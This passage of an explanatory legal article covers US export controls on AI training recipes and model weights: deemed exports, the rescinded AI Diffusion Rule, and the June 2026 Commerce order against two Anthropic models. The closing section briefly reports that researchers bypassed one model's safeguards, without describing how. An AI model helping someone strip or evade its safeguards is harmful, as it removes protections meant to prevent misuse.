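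Congress kept a narrower funding ban in the final law. For fiscal year 2026, the Department of War may not fund fundamental research that a university conducts in collaboration with institutions on the department's "1286 list", named after a section of a 2018 defense act. The department then extended the ban through policy memoranda to twelve more lists, including BIS's Entity List. It still calls international collaboration important, and its staff may not reject a proposal over co-authorship alone.

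The restrictions grew quickly in 2026. In July the Pentagon added two leading civilian universities, Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong, to its research blacklist (Frontado, *Pentagon expands blacklist to include China’s top civilian universities*, 2026). The same month, NSF moved from approving projects with restricted entities case by case to banning them (Quaggin, *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*, 2026). The Pentagon also ordered 30 universities to review their foreign ties or risk losing federal funding. By October, institutions had cut some of those ties (Peck, *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order*, 2026).

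None of these measures changes section 734.8. They restrict whom a funded researcher may work with, while the exclusion covers the results of the research. If the Pentagon funded the researcher's project and the foreign team was at Fudan, she could lose her funding over a collaboration in which everything she shared was outside the EAR. A privately funded researcher wouldn't face the funding ban.

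The funding bans are in some tension with NSDD-189, which directs agencies not to restrict the conduct of unclassified fundamental research unless a statute provides for it. The ban on collaborating with institutions on the 1286 list is based on a statute. The Pentagon extended the ban to other lists based at least partly on its own memoranda, so a university could argue that the extension goes beyond what the directive allows. The department could answer that it is only choosing what to fund.

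The bans could also affect the EAR exclusion indirectly. BIS's examples of national security controls include restrictions on the participation of non-citizens or "other categories of persons", and a ban on working with a listed university's employees looks a lot like such a restriction. If BIS agreed, a funded researcher who ignored the ban might lose the exclusion as well as the grant, while one who obeyed it could still use the exclusion once she was free to publish.

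According to AAU, a provision in the Senate's defense bill for fiscal year 2027 would make the Pentagon's research security program permanent by writing it into the US Code. It would also require universities that receive more than $50 million a year in federal research funding to have a chief research security officer. AAU's staff had not yet decided whether the provision would help or hurt.

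## When does sharing unpublished know-how with a foreign colleague need a license?

Sharing unpublished training know-how with a foreign colleague usually doesn't need a license, because the Commerce Control List currently appears to have no entry for general AI training methods. A license may be needed if the colleague is in an embargoed country or works for a restricted organization, or if the material also describes something on the list, such as an advanced chip. Sharing the know-how could also require a license if BIS added an entry for training methods.

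If the researcher's laboratory decides to keep her reward code and tuning notes private, the exclusions for published information and fundamental research no longer cover them. The code is then subject to the EAR as software, and the notes as technology. Some institutions are more cautious than the regulations require. Berkeley Lab's *Export Control Regulatory Agencies* warns staff that research software is subject to export controls if it isn't open source, but section 734.8 also excludes code that a researcher is free to publish and intends to publish.

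### Why the code and notes are EAR99

The best evidence that no entry covers training methods is that the government created new entries or sent a letter when it wanted to control something close to them. In January 2020, BIS created an entry for one kind of software that trains neural networks. In January 2025, it created ECCN 4E091 for advanced model weights, which it removed in November 2026. When the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026, it sent the company a letter. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay about that letter, concludes that Commerce was unlikely to have been able to rely on an ECCN instead, because the ECCN for weights came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which the administration had already abandoned.

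The entries closest to the researcher's work concern hardware. ECCNs 3A090 and 4A090 cover advanced chips and the computers that contain them, and 3E001 and 4E001 include the technology for those items. In November 2026, BIS extended the license requirements for advanced computing items and related software and technology to five more countries, including Singapore and Brazil, as Morrison Foerster explains. Other rules apply to certain items that someone knows will be used to design, build or run a supercomputer in China.

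Notes on designing an advanced chip would fall under these entries, but notes on training a model on such a chip generally wouldn't. If the researcher pasted a chip maker's confidential design details into her training notes to explain why a run was slow, she would have to classify that passage separately.

The rest of her notes and her reward code are EAR99. She can ask BIS to confirm this, but BIS warns that its classifications don't establish whether an item is subject to the EAR. A reply of "EAR99" therefore won't settle whether the fundamental research exclusion still protects her code.

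Exporters can still be penalized over EAR99 items. GlobalFoundries, a US chip manufacturer, paid a $500,000 civil penalty for sending wafers to a Chinese company on BIS's Entity List, a list of organizations that need a license to receive specified items. Some of the wafers were EAR99, and the rest came under an entry with light controls. The Indium Corporation of America paid $180,000 over EAR99 solder products it shipped to Russia. Both cases appear in BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*. If the researcher's foreign team belongs to a listed university, she may need a license for notes that she could send to a nearby unlisted university without one.

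### The 2020 control on neural-network software

The 2020 entry is the closest BIS has come to controlling a training method. It covered software "specially designed" to train a deep convolutional neural network, a type of model often used on images, to analyze satellite and other geospatial imagery. The software also had to do all of the following:

- give the user a graphical interface for picking out objects, such as vehicles or houses, as training examples
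- standardize the color, scale and rotation of those examples
- train the network to detect the object
- use the trained network to find the object in other images by matching rotational patterns

BIS (2020) required a license to export this software anywhere except Canada. According to Export Compliance Daily (2022), BIS thought the software might give the US or foreign governments an important military or intelligence advantage.

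The control was narrow because it covered only software with every listed feature. A general training library with no graphical interface, for example, was outside it. But a company couldn't necessarily avoid the control by splitting a product into separate programs. The law firm WSGR advised that the programs would likely be covered if they met all the criteria when working together, and that the control could then cover their source code too.

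BIS imposed the control for one year at first. It could extend the control twice, by a year each time, and go further only if the under secretary who runs the bureau found that national security or foreign policy justified it. BIS used both ordinary extensions, the second in BIS (2022). The official table, BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, says the software would become EAR99 on January 6, 2023, unless BIS renewed the control or moved the software to another entry. CustomsMobile's June 2026 copy of *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774* still shows that date.

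The control therefore appears to have lapsed almost four years ago. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2020) had anticipated this if the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates export controls, didn't also adopt the control.

### How BIS could add an entry

BIS could use the same temporary series, 0Y521, again. It created the series in *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2012) to control items that weren't yet on the list. The "Y" stands for the product group's letter, so the researcher's reward code would go under 0D521, for software, and her tuning notes under 0E521, for technology. The 0E521 part of the table is currently empty.

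To add an item, BIS needs the agreement of the Defense and State Departments. The item must provide at least a significant military or intelligence advantage to the United States, or there must be foreign policy reasons to control it. On the first ground, a method for filling in web forms would be a weak candidate, while one that made models much better at breaking into computer networks would be stronger. A new control can take effect on the day BIS publishes it, as the geospatial control did.

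Congress set up a slower process in 2018. Under 50 USC 4817, a section of ECRA, several agencies jointly identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. They must consider how far other countries have developed a technology, whether controls would hold back American work on it, and whether controls would limit its spread. The public can comment. The Commerce Department then sets the controls, which may include interim ones.

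BIS began the process in November 2018 by publishing a notice to ask the public how to define emerging technologies. One of the notice's 14 broad categories was AI and machine learning, which included reinforcement learning, computer vision and natural language processing. The researcher's whole field was therefore a candidate for control, but the notice itself imposed no controls, and BIS said in it that it was not seeking to extend its jurisdiction to fundamental research.

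Very little of that AI category became an export control on methods. The geospatial entry, which the law firm White & Case (2020) described as the first emerging technology control, covered one specialized product. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the statute, BIS must tell Congress each year what it has done under section 4817, including which critical technologies it has identified. In its report for fiscal year 2025, BIS said in two sentences that it had worked on the subject and that new controls would follow, without naming a technology.

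The provision on interim controls may matter more than the lists. Commerce cited it in the June 2026 letter to Anthropic, so a laboratory can't assume that a proposed rule and a comment period will come before its work needs a license.

As BIS has used them, neither the temporary 0Y521 series nor the section 4817 process applies to published methods. An 0Y521 entry applies only to items already subject to the EAR. If BIS listed the researcher's kind of recipe, the new entry would cover her private notes but not her paper or repository.

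### What counts as a release

Under section 734.13 of the EAR, a deemed export happens when someone releases technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Section 734.15 defines a release as letting a foreign person inspect an item in a way that reveals the technology or source code, or sharing them with that person orally or in writing. Berkeley Lab's examples include a demonstration, a briefing and a site visit.

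An inspection counts as a release only if it reveals technology or source code. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, BIS explained in 2016 that a brief look at an item isn't necessarily a release and that "theoretical or potential access" doesn't count as one. A researcher probably hasn't released her code if a visitor walks past a screen showing it, or if a foreign engineer has permission to open the folder but never does. But if she gives someone a password knowing that they will use it to open controlled files, she needs the same authorization as if she had sent the files herself.

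Sending unclassified technology abroad isn't an export if it stays end-to-end encrypted to BIS's standard the whole way and nobody intentionally stores it in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The researcher could therefore back up her encrypted notes to a server in Ireland without exporting them. She couldn't use this rule to share them with the foreign team, because the team would have to decrypt the notes to read them.

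If she repeats a paragraph of her published paper on her call with the team about a failing run, she exports nothing. Reading out an unpublished setting from her notes is an export if the setting counts as technology, meaning information necessary to develop or use the model. The same is true of suggesting a fix she has never written down, because an export can be spoken. Advice that anyone could find in a textbook is an exception. Both exports involve EAR99 technology, so she would need a license only because of where the team is, who they are or what they plan to do.

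BIS's definition of a deemed export excludes object code, the compiled form of a program that a computer runs and people can't easily read. If the laboratory gave a foreign colleague in the next office a compiled copy of the reward program, that would not be a deemed export, though emailing the copy abroad would still be an ordinary export. The exclusion is of limited use in AI because researchers write much of their training code in Python and usually share it as source code.

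### Which country counts

BIS treats a deemed export as going to the recipient's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. An engineer born in Iran who later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian, as does a Chinese citizen who has since become a permanent resident of Canada.

Showing source code to green-card holders or refugees inside the United States isn't an export, because they aren't foreign persons. But a green-card holder who takes the code to Shanghai on a laptop has exported it to China, unless the encryption rule applies.

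The ITAR rule is stricter about nationality. The State Department treats a release of technical data as an export to every country where the person has ever been a citizen or is now a permanent resident. A release to the Iranian-born Canadian engineer is therefore an export to both Iran and Canada, and the department generally denies applications for countries under US arms embargoes, including Iran. A laboratory could have to keep her off a defense project while giving her full access to EAR-controlled work.

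The table shows how the EAR would apply to four colleagues working in the United States. The last column shows what would happen if BIS listed the code and notes under the same terms as the geospatial software.

| Colleague | Code and notes as EAR99 | If BIS required a license for every country except Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian citizen | No license | No license |
| Chinese citizen | Usually no license | License |
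| Iranian citizen | Usually no BIS license, but Treasury's rules need a check | License |
| Green-card holder born in China | Not an export | Not an export |

Whether the usual answer applies to the Chinese colleague depends on what the researcher knows. If the colleague has told her that he will send the code to a listed university in China, she can't treat sharing it with him as an ordinary release to a coworker.

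The Iranian colleague's case needs the most care. BIS's license requirements for releases to Iranians inside the United States generally follow the control list, so EAR99 notes usually need no BIS license. Treasury's separate sanctions on Iran forbid a person to release technology, even inside the United States, if that person knows or has reason to know that it is intended for Iran. The laboratory would be wise to get advice on both sets of rules before she shares the notes.

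Nationality also matters inside the foreign team. If a company in Norway shows US technology to a Brazilian engineer on the team, it makes a "deemed reexport" to Brazil. The company can share EAR99 notes with him if sending them to Norway or Brazil requires no license. If the notes were on BIS's control list and BIS had licensed the company to receive them, the company might be able to share them with him without a second license. One way requires him to be a regular employee and the company to have procedures to prevent the notes from being diverted. The company would also have to screen him for substantive contacts with arms-embargoed countries, have him sign a nondisclosure agreement and keep records.

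### The exception for chip technology

BIS doesn't always require a license for deemed exports, even for technology it controls tightly. Since October 2022, US companies have needed no license under the advanced-chip controls to release chip and chipmaking technology to Chinese nationals in the United States, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *BIS' Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (2024). They still need a license to email a controlled chip design to Shanghai.

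BIS and the other agencies involved judged that the national security benefit of access to foreign talent outweighed the risk of engineers unlawfully passing technology to China. When BIS asked the public about the exclusion, commenters mostly supported it. They said a license requirement would interfere with recruitment and force companies to remove experienced employees.

The inspector general didn't dispute that policy but objected that BIS relied on companies to track who had access and had no program to check whether their controls worked. BIS at first resisted writing a plan to reduce the risk, but in August 2024 it agreed to act and said it would do more outreach to companies. The main changes in BIS's November 2026 amendment don't include the exclusion.

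This is fairly strong evidence of how BIS would treat foreign staff if it controlled training methods. Laboratories could make the same argument about recruitment that chip companies made, and the AI Diffusion Rule also had an exclusion for deemed exports. But BIS gave the geospatial software no such exclusion, and Davis Wright Tremaine warned companies at the time that letting non-Canadian foreign employees use the software could be an unlawful deemed export.

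### Are weights technology, source code or object code?

The researcher's laboratory also has to decide how to classify the model weights. Giving them to a foreign colleague in the United States is a deemed export if they are technology or source code, but not if they are object code. Sending them abroad is an export in either case.

BIS listed model weights under a technology entry in 2025. Law professor Alan Rozenshtein, quoted in the Harvard Law Review essay, also calls them "the actual technology item itself". According to the essay, too, access to the weights is probably a release of technology. This fits BIS's definition of technology reasonably well, because weights are necessary to run a model and to train it further, although a person who reads a file of weights learns almost nothing about how to do either.

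In that respect weights are more like object code, because a computer uses them and people can't read them. BIS excludes object code even though engineers can sometimes recover source code from it, so the fact that someone could work out part of the training method from the weights doesn't by itself distinguish the two. However, BIS defines object code as something that a programming system produces from source code, while a training run produces weights from data, and no programmer ever wrote a readable version of them.

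"Source code" is the least convincing label, for the same reason. "Technology" is the safest assumption for a laboratory, though the label makes little practical difference while weights are EAR99. It would matter a great deal to foreign staff if BIS listed weights again or sent the laboratory a letter like the one to Anthropic, which, as written, covered releases to any foreign national.

### How long a license takes

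If the researcher needed a license, she would apply to BIS, where a licensing officer would check the classification, the recipient and the intended use. BIS can refer an application to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, which have 30 days to make a recommendation. If the agencies disagree, the case goes to an interagency committee and, if necessary, to a more senior one, according to *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

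BIS processed about 30,500 applications in calendar year 2025, in an average of 62 days. BIS compares this with 60 days in 2024 and a statutory benchmark of 90, and notes that the government was shut down for 43 days. A July 2026 letter to BIS, posted on the website of the Senate Banking Committee (2026), instead compares it with the 2023 average of 38 days. The letter attributes the slowdown to the loss of about a fifth of the Commerce Department's staff and cites reports that some routine applications were on hold indefinitely.

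Licenses to export chips to allies such as Canada and Japan took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025, according to industry data in Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. The same article reports that BIS handled nearly 38,000 applications in fiscal year 2023, with an approval rate of 85 percent. CSIS found that the exporters it surveyed waited much longer than the official average, but its sample leaned toward the semiconductor industry.

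None of these figures is a good estimate of how long a laboratory would wait before it could show source code to a new employee. BIS's average covers every kind of export, with no separate figure for deemed exports alongside it. Even two months would be a serious delay, because an AI team might run dozens of experiments in that time.

### Enforcement

BIS's enforcement record mostly involves goods. Its list of criminal convictions for fiscal year 2025 includes many cases involving firearms, aircraft parts and electronics. Yuksel Senbol's case is one of the few about information. BIS says she passed data related to Air Force technology to a foreign national. She received 15 months in prison on charges that included fraud, money laundering and violations of ECRA and the Arms Export Control Act.

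Prosecutors have also used trade secret law in cases about commercial know-how. In May 2025, Liming Li received a prison sentence of a year and a day for possessing trade secrets. BIS describes the case more broadly, as the theft of trade secrets and the export of technology to China. BIS also lists the arrest of a Chinese national for the alleged theft of AI trade secrets from Google among its joint enforcement efforts.

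When someone steals a training recipe, trade secret law has an advantage over export law for a prosecutor because the charge doesn't depend on an ECCN. An export charge over an EAR99 file depends on who received it, where it went or what it was for. An employee who copies the researcher's reward code for a foreign rival could therefore go to prison even if the export needed no license. The researcher doesn't run that risk when she helps the foreign team with the laboratory's agreement.

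### Technology control plans

A technology control plan sets out in writing who in an organization may see controlled information and how the organization prevents others from accessing it. Universities, national laboratories and defense contractors use these plans when foreign staff work near controlled projects. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* recommends them for AI laboratories. It describes foreign nationals as a substantial part of the US AI workforce in key technical fields but gives no figure.

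The article mainly covers what publicly available models can tell their users, but it recommends these plans for a laboratory's internal models, which may not yet have all their safeguards. A foreign employee might ask such a model about missile guidance and get an answer that the ITAR controls. The proposed plan combines logs of what employees ask the models with staff screening, limits on digital and physical access, training in the export rules and regular audits.

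The researcher's laboratory doesn't need a plan this elaborate for EAR99 code and notes, but it would benefit from a simple one. The plan would first record how each part of the recipe is classified, who decided and when. The laboratory could keep the reward code in a separate repository, with a list of who can open it and a log of who has. It would store anything from a chip maker or a defense sponsor elsewhere, with tighter access. For each foreign person on the list, the laboratory would record the most recent citizenship or permanent residency, and for a defense project the earlier citizenships too.

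These records would be most useful on the day the rules changed. If BIS listed the code or sent the laboratory a letter, the laboratory could see which employees needed a license, suspend their access and apply for their licenses while everyone else kept working. Without the records, it might have to suspend the whole team's access until it had identified those employees.

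## How did the 2025 AI Diffusion Rule treat model weights?

The AI Diffusion Rule would have required a license to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to any country. It exempted published weights, and it put no export control on the methods, code or notes used to train a model. Nobody had to comply with the weights control, because BIS announced two days before the compliance date that it would not enforce the rule. The rule is still relevant to training methods because BIS had to explain why it was controlling weights but not the other parts of an AI model.

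The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the rule as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) in January, in the last week of the Biden administration. Most of it dealt with exports of advanced chips. It controlled model weights through a single new entry on the Commerce Control List, ECCN 4E091.

### What the entry covered

ECCN 4E091 covered the "parameters" of an AI model trained with 10^26 or more operations. BIS defined a parameter as any value learned during training, so the entry could cover the researcher's weights but not her paper, reward code or tuning notes. It also couldn't cover her hyperparameters, because she chooses them before a run.

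An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. BIS showed how to count them for a simple layer with N weights. Running one piece of data forward through the layer takes 2N operations, one multiplication and one addition for each weight. Working backward to find how each weight should change takes another 4N. Training on D pieces of data therefore takes 6 × N × D operations.

If the researcher's model had 8 billion weights and was trained on 10 trillion pieces of text, its training would have taken about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, roughly 1/200 of the entry's threshold of 10^26. A model with a trillion weights, all used on every piece of text, would reach the threshold after about 17 trillion pieces.

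The count of training operations included the initial training run, fine-tuning and any other later training. It excluded data collection and curation, except for some data generated by another model. If more than 10 percent of the operations involved training on unpublished data from a single model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data. If that model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it.

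A small model could therefore need a license because of the larger model whose answers it was trained on. Suppose a laboratory used 10^24 operations to train a small model, mostly on unpublished answers from a closed model that had taken 3 × 10^26 operations to train. The small model's total would then be more than 3 × 10^26 operations. If the laboratory had published the answers first, it could have left the larger model's training operations out of the total.

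Reinforcement learning raises the same issue, since the model generates its own training data by attempting tasks. BIS treated different saved versions of a model as one model. A laboratory that spent more than 10 percent of its operations learning from unpublished attempts would apparently have had to count the operations that produced the attempts, as well as those that updated the weights. Counting both wouldn't have brought a small web-form model near the threshold, but it could have mattered to a developer whose model was just below it.

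### Who could receive the weights

BIS required a license to send these weights to any destination, but made an exception for companies from the United States and 18 partners. Most of the partners were in Western Europe, and the others were Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Switzerland, Israel and India were not among them.

The exception, called License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA), depended mainly on where a company or its ultimate parent had its headquarters. A company from a listed place could receive the weights at an office almost anywhere, but not in Macau, China or another country under a US arms embargo.

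| Recipient of closed weights covered by 4E091 | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Norwegian company, in Norway or at its office in Brazil | No license, if the storage met BIS's security conditions |
| Norwegian company's office in Shanghai | License |
| Brazilian company, in Brazil or at its office in Norway | License, which BIS would presumptively deny |
| Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany | License, which BIS would presumptively deny |
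| Chinese citizen on the permanent staff of a US laboratory | No license for access inside the United States |

In its introduction to the rule, BIS was inconsistent about how it would review applications. It stated a presumption of denial for every application involving these weights, but elsewhere stated a presumption of approval for the listed destinations. The regulation itself, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI policies as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, applied the presumption of denial to recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent outside the listed places and set no presumption for other recipients.

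The security conditions required the recipient to keep the weights on devices that no other organization used, vet the staff who could enter the data center unescorted, and limit how fast data could leave through every connection to the weights. If a connection was fast enough for someone to extract the weights within six months, the recipient could offer access only through a narrow interface, such as one for sending questions to the model. Extracting a 2-terabyte file in six months requires a speed of about 130 kilobytes a second, which is slower than an ordinary home internet connection. BIS gave companies until January 2026 to meet these conditions.

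The rule treated foreign staff more leniently. BIS waived the license requirement for deemed exports to "permanent regular employees" of companies from the United States and the listed partners. A US laboratory could therefore have let a Chinese engineer on its permanent staff work with the weights without a license. The waiver didn't mention visiting students or short-term guests, so a laboratory would have had to check whether they fit the definition before giving them access.

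BIS also used a "foreign direct product rule" to claim jurisdiction over some weights trained entirely abroad. Rules of this type extend the EAR to foreign-made items produced with certain US technology or equipment, in this case advanced chips and servers that were themselves subject to the EAR. If a French laboratory had used such chips in Paris to train a closed model with 3 × 10^26 operations, it would have needed a US license to send the weights to a Brazilian company. Fine-tuning the trained model on other chips wouldn't have removed the license requirement.

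Finally, BIS warned US cloud companies about training covered models for customers with parent companies outside the listed places, since the customer might send the finished weights to the parent's country. According to National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster*, this warning effectively restricted renting computing power to Chinese developers, and that gap in the controls appeared to reopen when BIS abandoned the rule. BIS has since narrowed the gap with its November 2026 controls on data centers.

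### Published weights and weaker closed models

Two notes to the entry exempted a large number of models. Note 1 exempted weights that were "published" as defined in section 734.7, regardless of how many operations were used to train them. Any doubt about whether weights released under a restrictive license count as "published" would therefore have applied to the new control too.

Note 1 also let a company train a published model further and keep the result private. The extra training could use up to 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of a number set by Note 2, whichever was higher. BIS's introduction gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25, but the regulation, which is the binding text, gives 2.5 × 10^25. The lower figure was probably a slip, since 2.5 × 10^25 is exactly a quarter of the 10^26 threshold.

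Note 2 exempted closed models trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the most capable published model using the most efficient published methods. An exporter would identify the most capable published model by a range of widely used benchmarks.

Suppose the best published model took 2 × 10^26 operations and no published method could have matched it with fewer. The cutoff is then 2 × 10^26. A quarter of that is 5 × 10^25, which is higher than 2.5 × 10^25, so it becomes the limit on further training.

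| Closed model | Total operations | Covered by 4E091? |
|---|---|---|
| The published model with 4 × 10^25 of further training | 2.4 × 10^26 | No, because the further training is below 5 × 10^25 |
| The published model with 6 × 10^25 of further training | 2.6 × 10^26 | Yes |
| A new model trained from scratch | 1.5 × 10^26 | No, because it is below the cutoff |
| A larger new model trained from scratch | 3 × 10^26 | Yes |

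The cutoff could be lower than the number of operations used to train the published model. If its developer had trained it inefficiently, and a published method could have matched it with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, the cutoff would be 1.2 × 10^26. The closed version would then need a license, because its 4 × 10^25 operations of further training would exceed a quarter of the cutoff, which is 3 × 10^25.

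This is the only place where published training methods affected the control. An efficient method could lower the cutoff, leaving fewer closed models exempt. But BIS added that the cutoff "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements," so a better method published later wouldn't bring an exempt model back under control.

BIS described Note 2 as an exemption for closed models less powerful than the best open one, but the note compared the number of training operations rather than the models' performance. In the example above, a laboratory with an unusually good private recipe could have used 1.9 × 10^26 operations to train a closed model that beat every published model and been free to export the weights, while a laboratory with a poor recipe could have used 3 × 10^26 on a worse model and needed a license. An exporter who was unsure could ask BIS for a classification, or rely on any existing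 BIS guidance or technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department.

The exemption would also have grown whenever anyone published a better model. Nothing in Note 2 limited it to American models, so a Chinese company could have loosened the US control on closed weights by publishing a strong enough model. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal or divert the weights of a closed model when they could download a better one.

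### Why BIS controlled weights but not recipes

BIS controlled weights for several reasons. A model without trained weights produces meaningless output. Anyone with the weights can more easily remove the safeguards that stop a model from helping with, for example, a chemical weapon. Weights are also easy to copy, so a single theft could be impossible to undo.

By contrast, BIS considered the other parts of a model harder to keep secret and less useful on their own. It observed that basic architectures and supporting code were often "either publicly documented or subject to reverse engineering," and that working them out could be much easier than training new weights. A country that obtained them would still need either the finished weights or thousands of advanced chips to train its own. BIS was already restricting the chips, so a separate control on code might have seemed unnecessary.

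This argument is reasonable for a basic architecture or an ordinary training loop, but much less convincing for a private recipe that works better than the public ones. The main evidence against it comes from BIS itself, which cited "proprietary algorithmic advances" that let closed developers get more capability from the same computing resources when it explained why closed models were ahead of open ones. If those advances were easy to reverse engineer, they wouldn't have given closed developers much of a lead.

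A better recipe can also make up for a shortage of chips. Suppose a foreign laboratory has enough chips for 5 × 10^25 operations, and a leaked recipe makes each operation twice as productive. It could then train a model as good as one that would have taken 10^26 operations with the old recipe. The chip controls would still limit how much computing the laboratory can do, but they would no longer limit its results as much as BIS intended. BIS's argument shows that a recipe is of little use to someone with no chips, but it doesn't cover a laboratory that has half the chips it wants.

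The argument is weaker still for a recipe like the researcher's, which starts from an existing model. A foreign team could download published weights and apply her reinforcement learning method to them, without repeating the most expensive part of the training. The number of chips needed would depend on the model and the task, but for filling in web forms it might be far fewer than the thousands BIS had in mind.

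BIS partly addressed private recipes elsewhere in the rule. Its security guidelines for approved data centers put "proprietary techniques used for advanced AI training" in the same high-security category as advanced weights. Any facility that stored weights under the AIA exception had to meet the same guideline. The guideline was meant to protect techniques stored there from theft. It didn't require a laboratory to get a license before sharing its own technique with a foreign colleague.

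The guidelines end by exempting "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code" from all their provisions, according to the text in AGORA. A laboratory could therefore publish a training technique online even if it had previously kept it under the strictest security.

Controlling weights alone has a practical justification that BIS didn't give. A weights file is a single object that an exporter can check against a numerical threshold, while a training recipe is spread across code, notes and people's memories. Two engineers might disagree about which part of the recipe makes the model good. An entry for "advanced training techniques" would have needed a definition that a laboratory could apply before every call with a foreign colleague, and no obvious one exists. BIS could have written a narrow entry, as it did for geospatial software in 2020, but a laboratory might have found a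 different technique with the same effect.

### Why BIS left open weights alone

BIS gave several reasons for exempting open weights. In January 2025 it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones. It also thought the benefits of letting developers publish weights without a license outweighed the risks "for now." Small research groups could use open weights to study safety and defend against cyberattacks, and small companies could build products such as translation tools. Governments and independent researchers could examine the models for dangers.

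The words "for now" suggest that BIS was making a choice it could later reverse, but Note 1 exempts published weights "in accordance with § 734.7," which suggests that they were already outside the EAR. Both can be true, because BIS couldn't have controlled published weights through an ordinary entry on the list, but it could have tried to write an exception into section 734.7, as it did for encryption software and firearm files. BIS promised to keep monitoring the risks of open models and to consider what action to take if those risks grew.

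It is unclear whether any open-weight model has passed 10^26 operations since then. A model's size is a poor guide, because many large models use only some of their weights on each piece of text and can therefore stay well below that threshold. Training a model that has a trillion weights but uses 50 billion at a time takes about 6 × 50 billion operations for each piece. The model would need more than 300 trillion pieces of text to reach 10^26, about 20 times as many as a model that uses all trillion weights. Passing the threshold would not have affected the published model itself, but it could have raised the cutoff in Note 2 and exempted more closed models.

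### How the rule ended

BIS made the rule effective on January 13, 2025, but gave exporters until May 15 to comply with most of it. On May 13, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, had told enforcement officials not to enforce it. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2025) reported at the time that the department planned to publish a formal rescission notice and a replacement rule. According to Morrison Foerster, the decision came amid protests from industry and from US partners and allies.

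BIS also issued a policy statement on advanced chips used to train AI models, advice on preventing the diversion of chips, and guidance on Chinese-made chips with the announcement, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. All three concerned chips, so none of them replaced the control on weights.

The formal rescission took another eighteen months. BIS had said it wouldn't enforce 4E091, but an instruction to enforcement officials doesn't repeal a regulation, so exporters were still formally subject to it. Morrison Foerster describes a lack of clarity in this period about parts of the rule that codified earlier BIS guidance. The Commerce Department also sent its June 2026 letter to Anthropic during this period.

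BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, in the same rule that introduced the new data center controls, and confirmed that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced." The two parts that survive do not control weights. Morrison Foerster identifies them as a license exception for companies that manufacture advanced chips and related equipment, and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing hardware.

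### What applies to weights now

With 4E091 gone, no entry on the Commerce Control List appears to name model weights. Closed weights that are subject to the EAR would therefore normally be EAR99, even if training them took far more than 10^26 operations. A laboratory can usually send them to a company in Norway or Brazil without a license. It also no longer has to meet the storage conditions, although it still has commercial reasons to keep the weights secure.

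There may be exceptions for specialized models. ECCN 4E001, for example, covers technology for developing "intrusion software," a category of hacking tools. A laboratory that trained a model mainly to write such tools would have to consider whether the weights count as that technology. A model built for a weapon could fall under the ITAR instead.

A laboratory may still need a license for the weights, as for any other EAR99 item, because of their destination, recipient or intended use, or because it has received a letter like Anthropic's.

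Weights trained abroad are now less likely to be subject to the EAR. The special rule for foreign-trained weights applied only to items in 4E091, so without that entry it no longer covers anything. The French laboratory in the earlier example would no longer need a US license just because it trained its model on advanced chips subject to the EAR.

The rescission didn't change the status of published weights, which are still outside the EAR. It also didn't affect the rest of the researcher's recipe, which 4E091 never covered.

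## Is using a hosted model an export?

Using a hosted model is probably not an export under BIS's long-standing reading of its own rules. A hosted model runs on its developer's servers, and users send it requests over the internet without receiving a copy. BIS has treated this kind of remote use of software as outside the EAR since at least 2009. But for eighteen days in June 2026, the Commerce Department acted as though using two of Anthropic's models was an export, and no court appears to have decided whether it could legally do so.

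The researcher's laboratory could share her computer-use model with the foreign team by hosting it. The team would send the model tasks and get back clicks and keystrokes, while the weights, reward code and notes stayed with the laboratory.

### The June 2026 order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

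The government then learned of a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. The administration tried to get Anthropic to pause the release and failed, an official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). At 5:21 pm Eastern time on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

Lutnick's letter to Anthropic was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell one company that it now needs a license for a particular export. According to a Bloomberg report, reprinted as News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Anthropic had to get a license before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located." The requirement applied until further notice, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for breaking it.

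The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees as well as its customers, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The programmer Simon Willison ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, and the model stopped answering at 9:59 pm, less than five hours after the letter arrived (Willison, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026).

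The two sides disagreed about how serious the bypass was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the government called the bypass grave and said Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic described the results as minor and later reported that several weaker models could match them.

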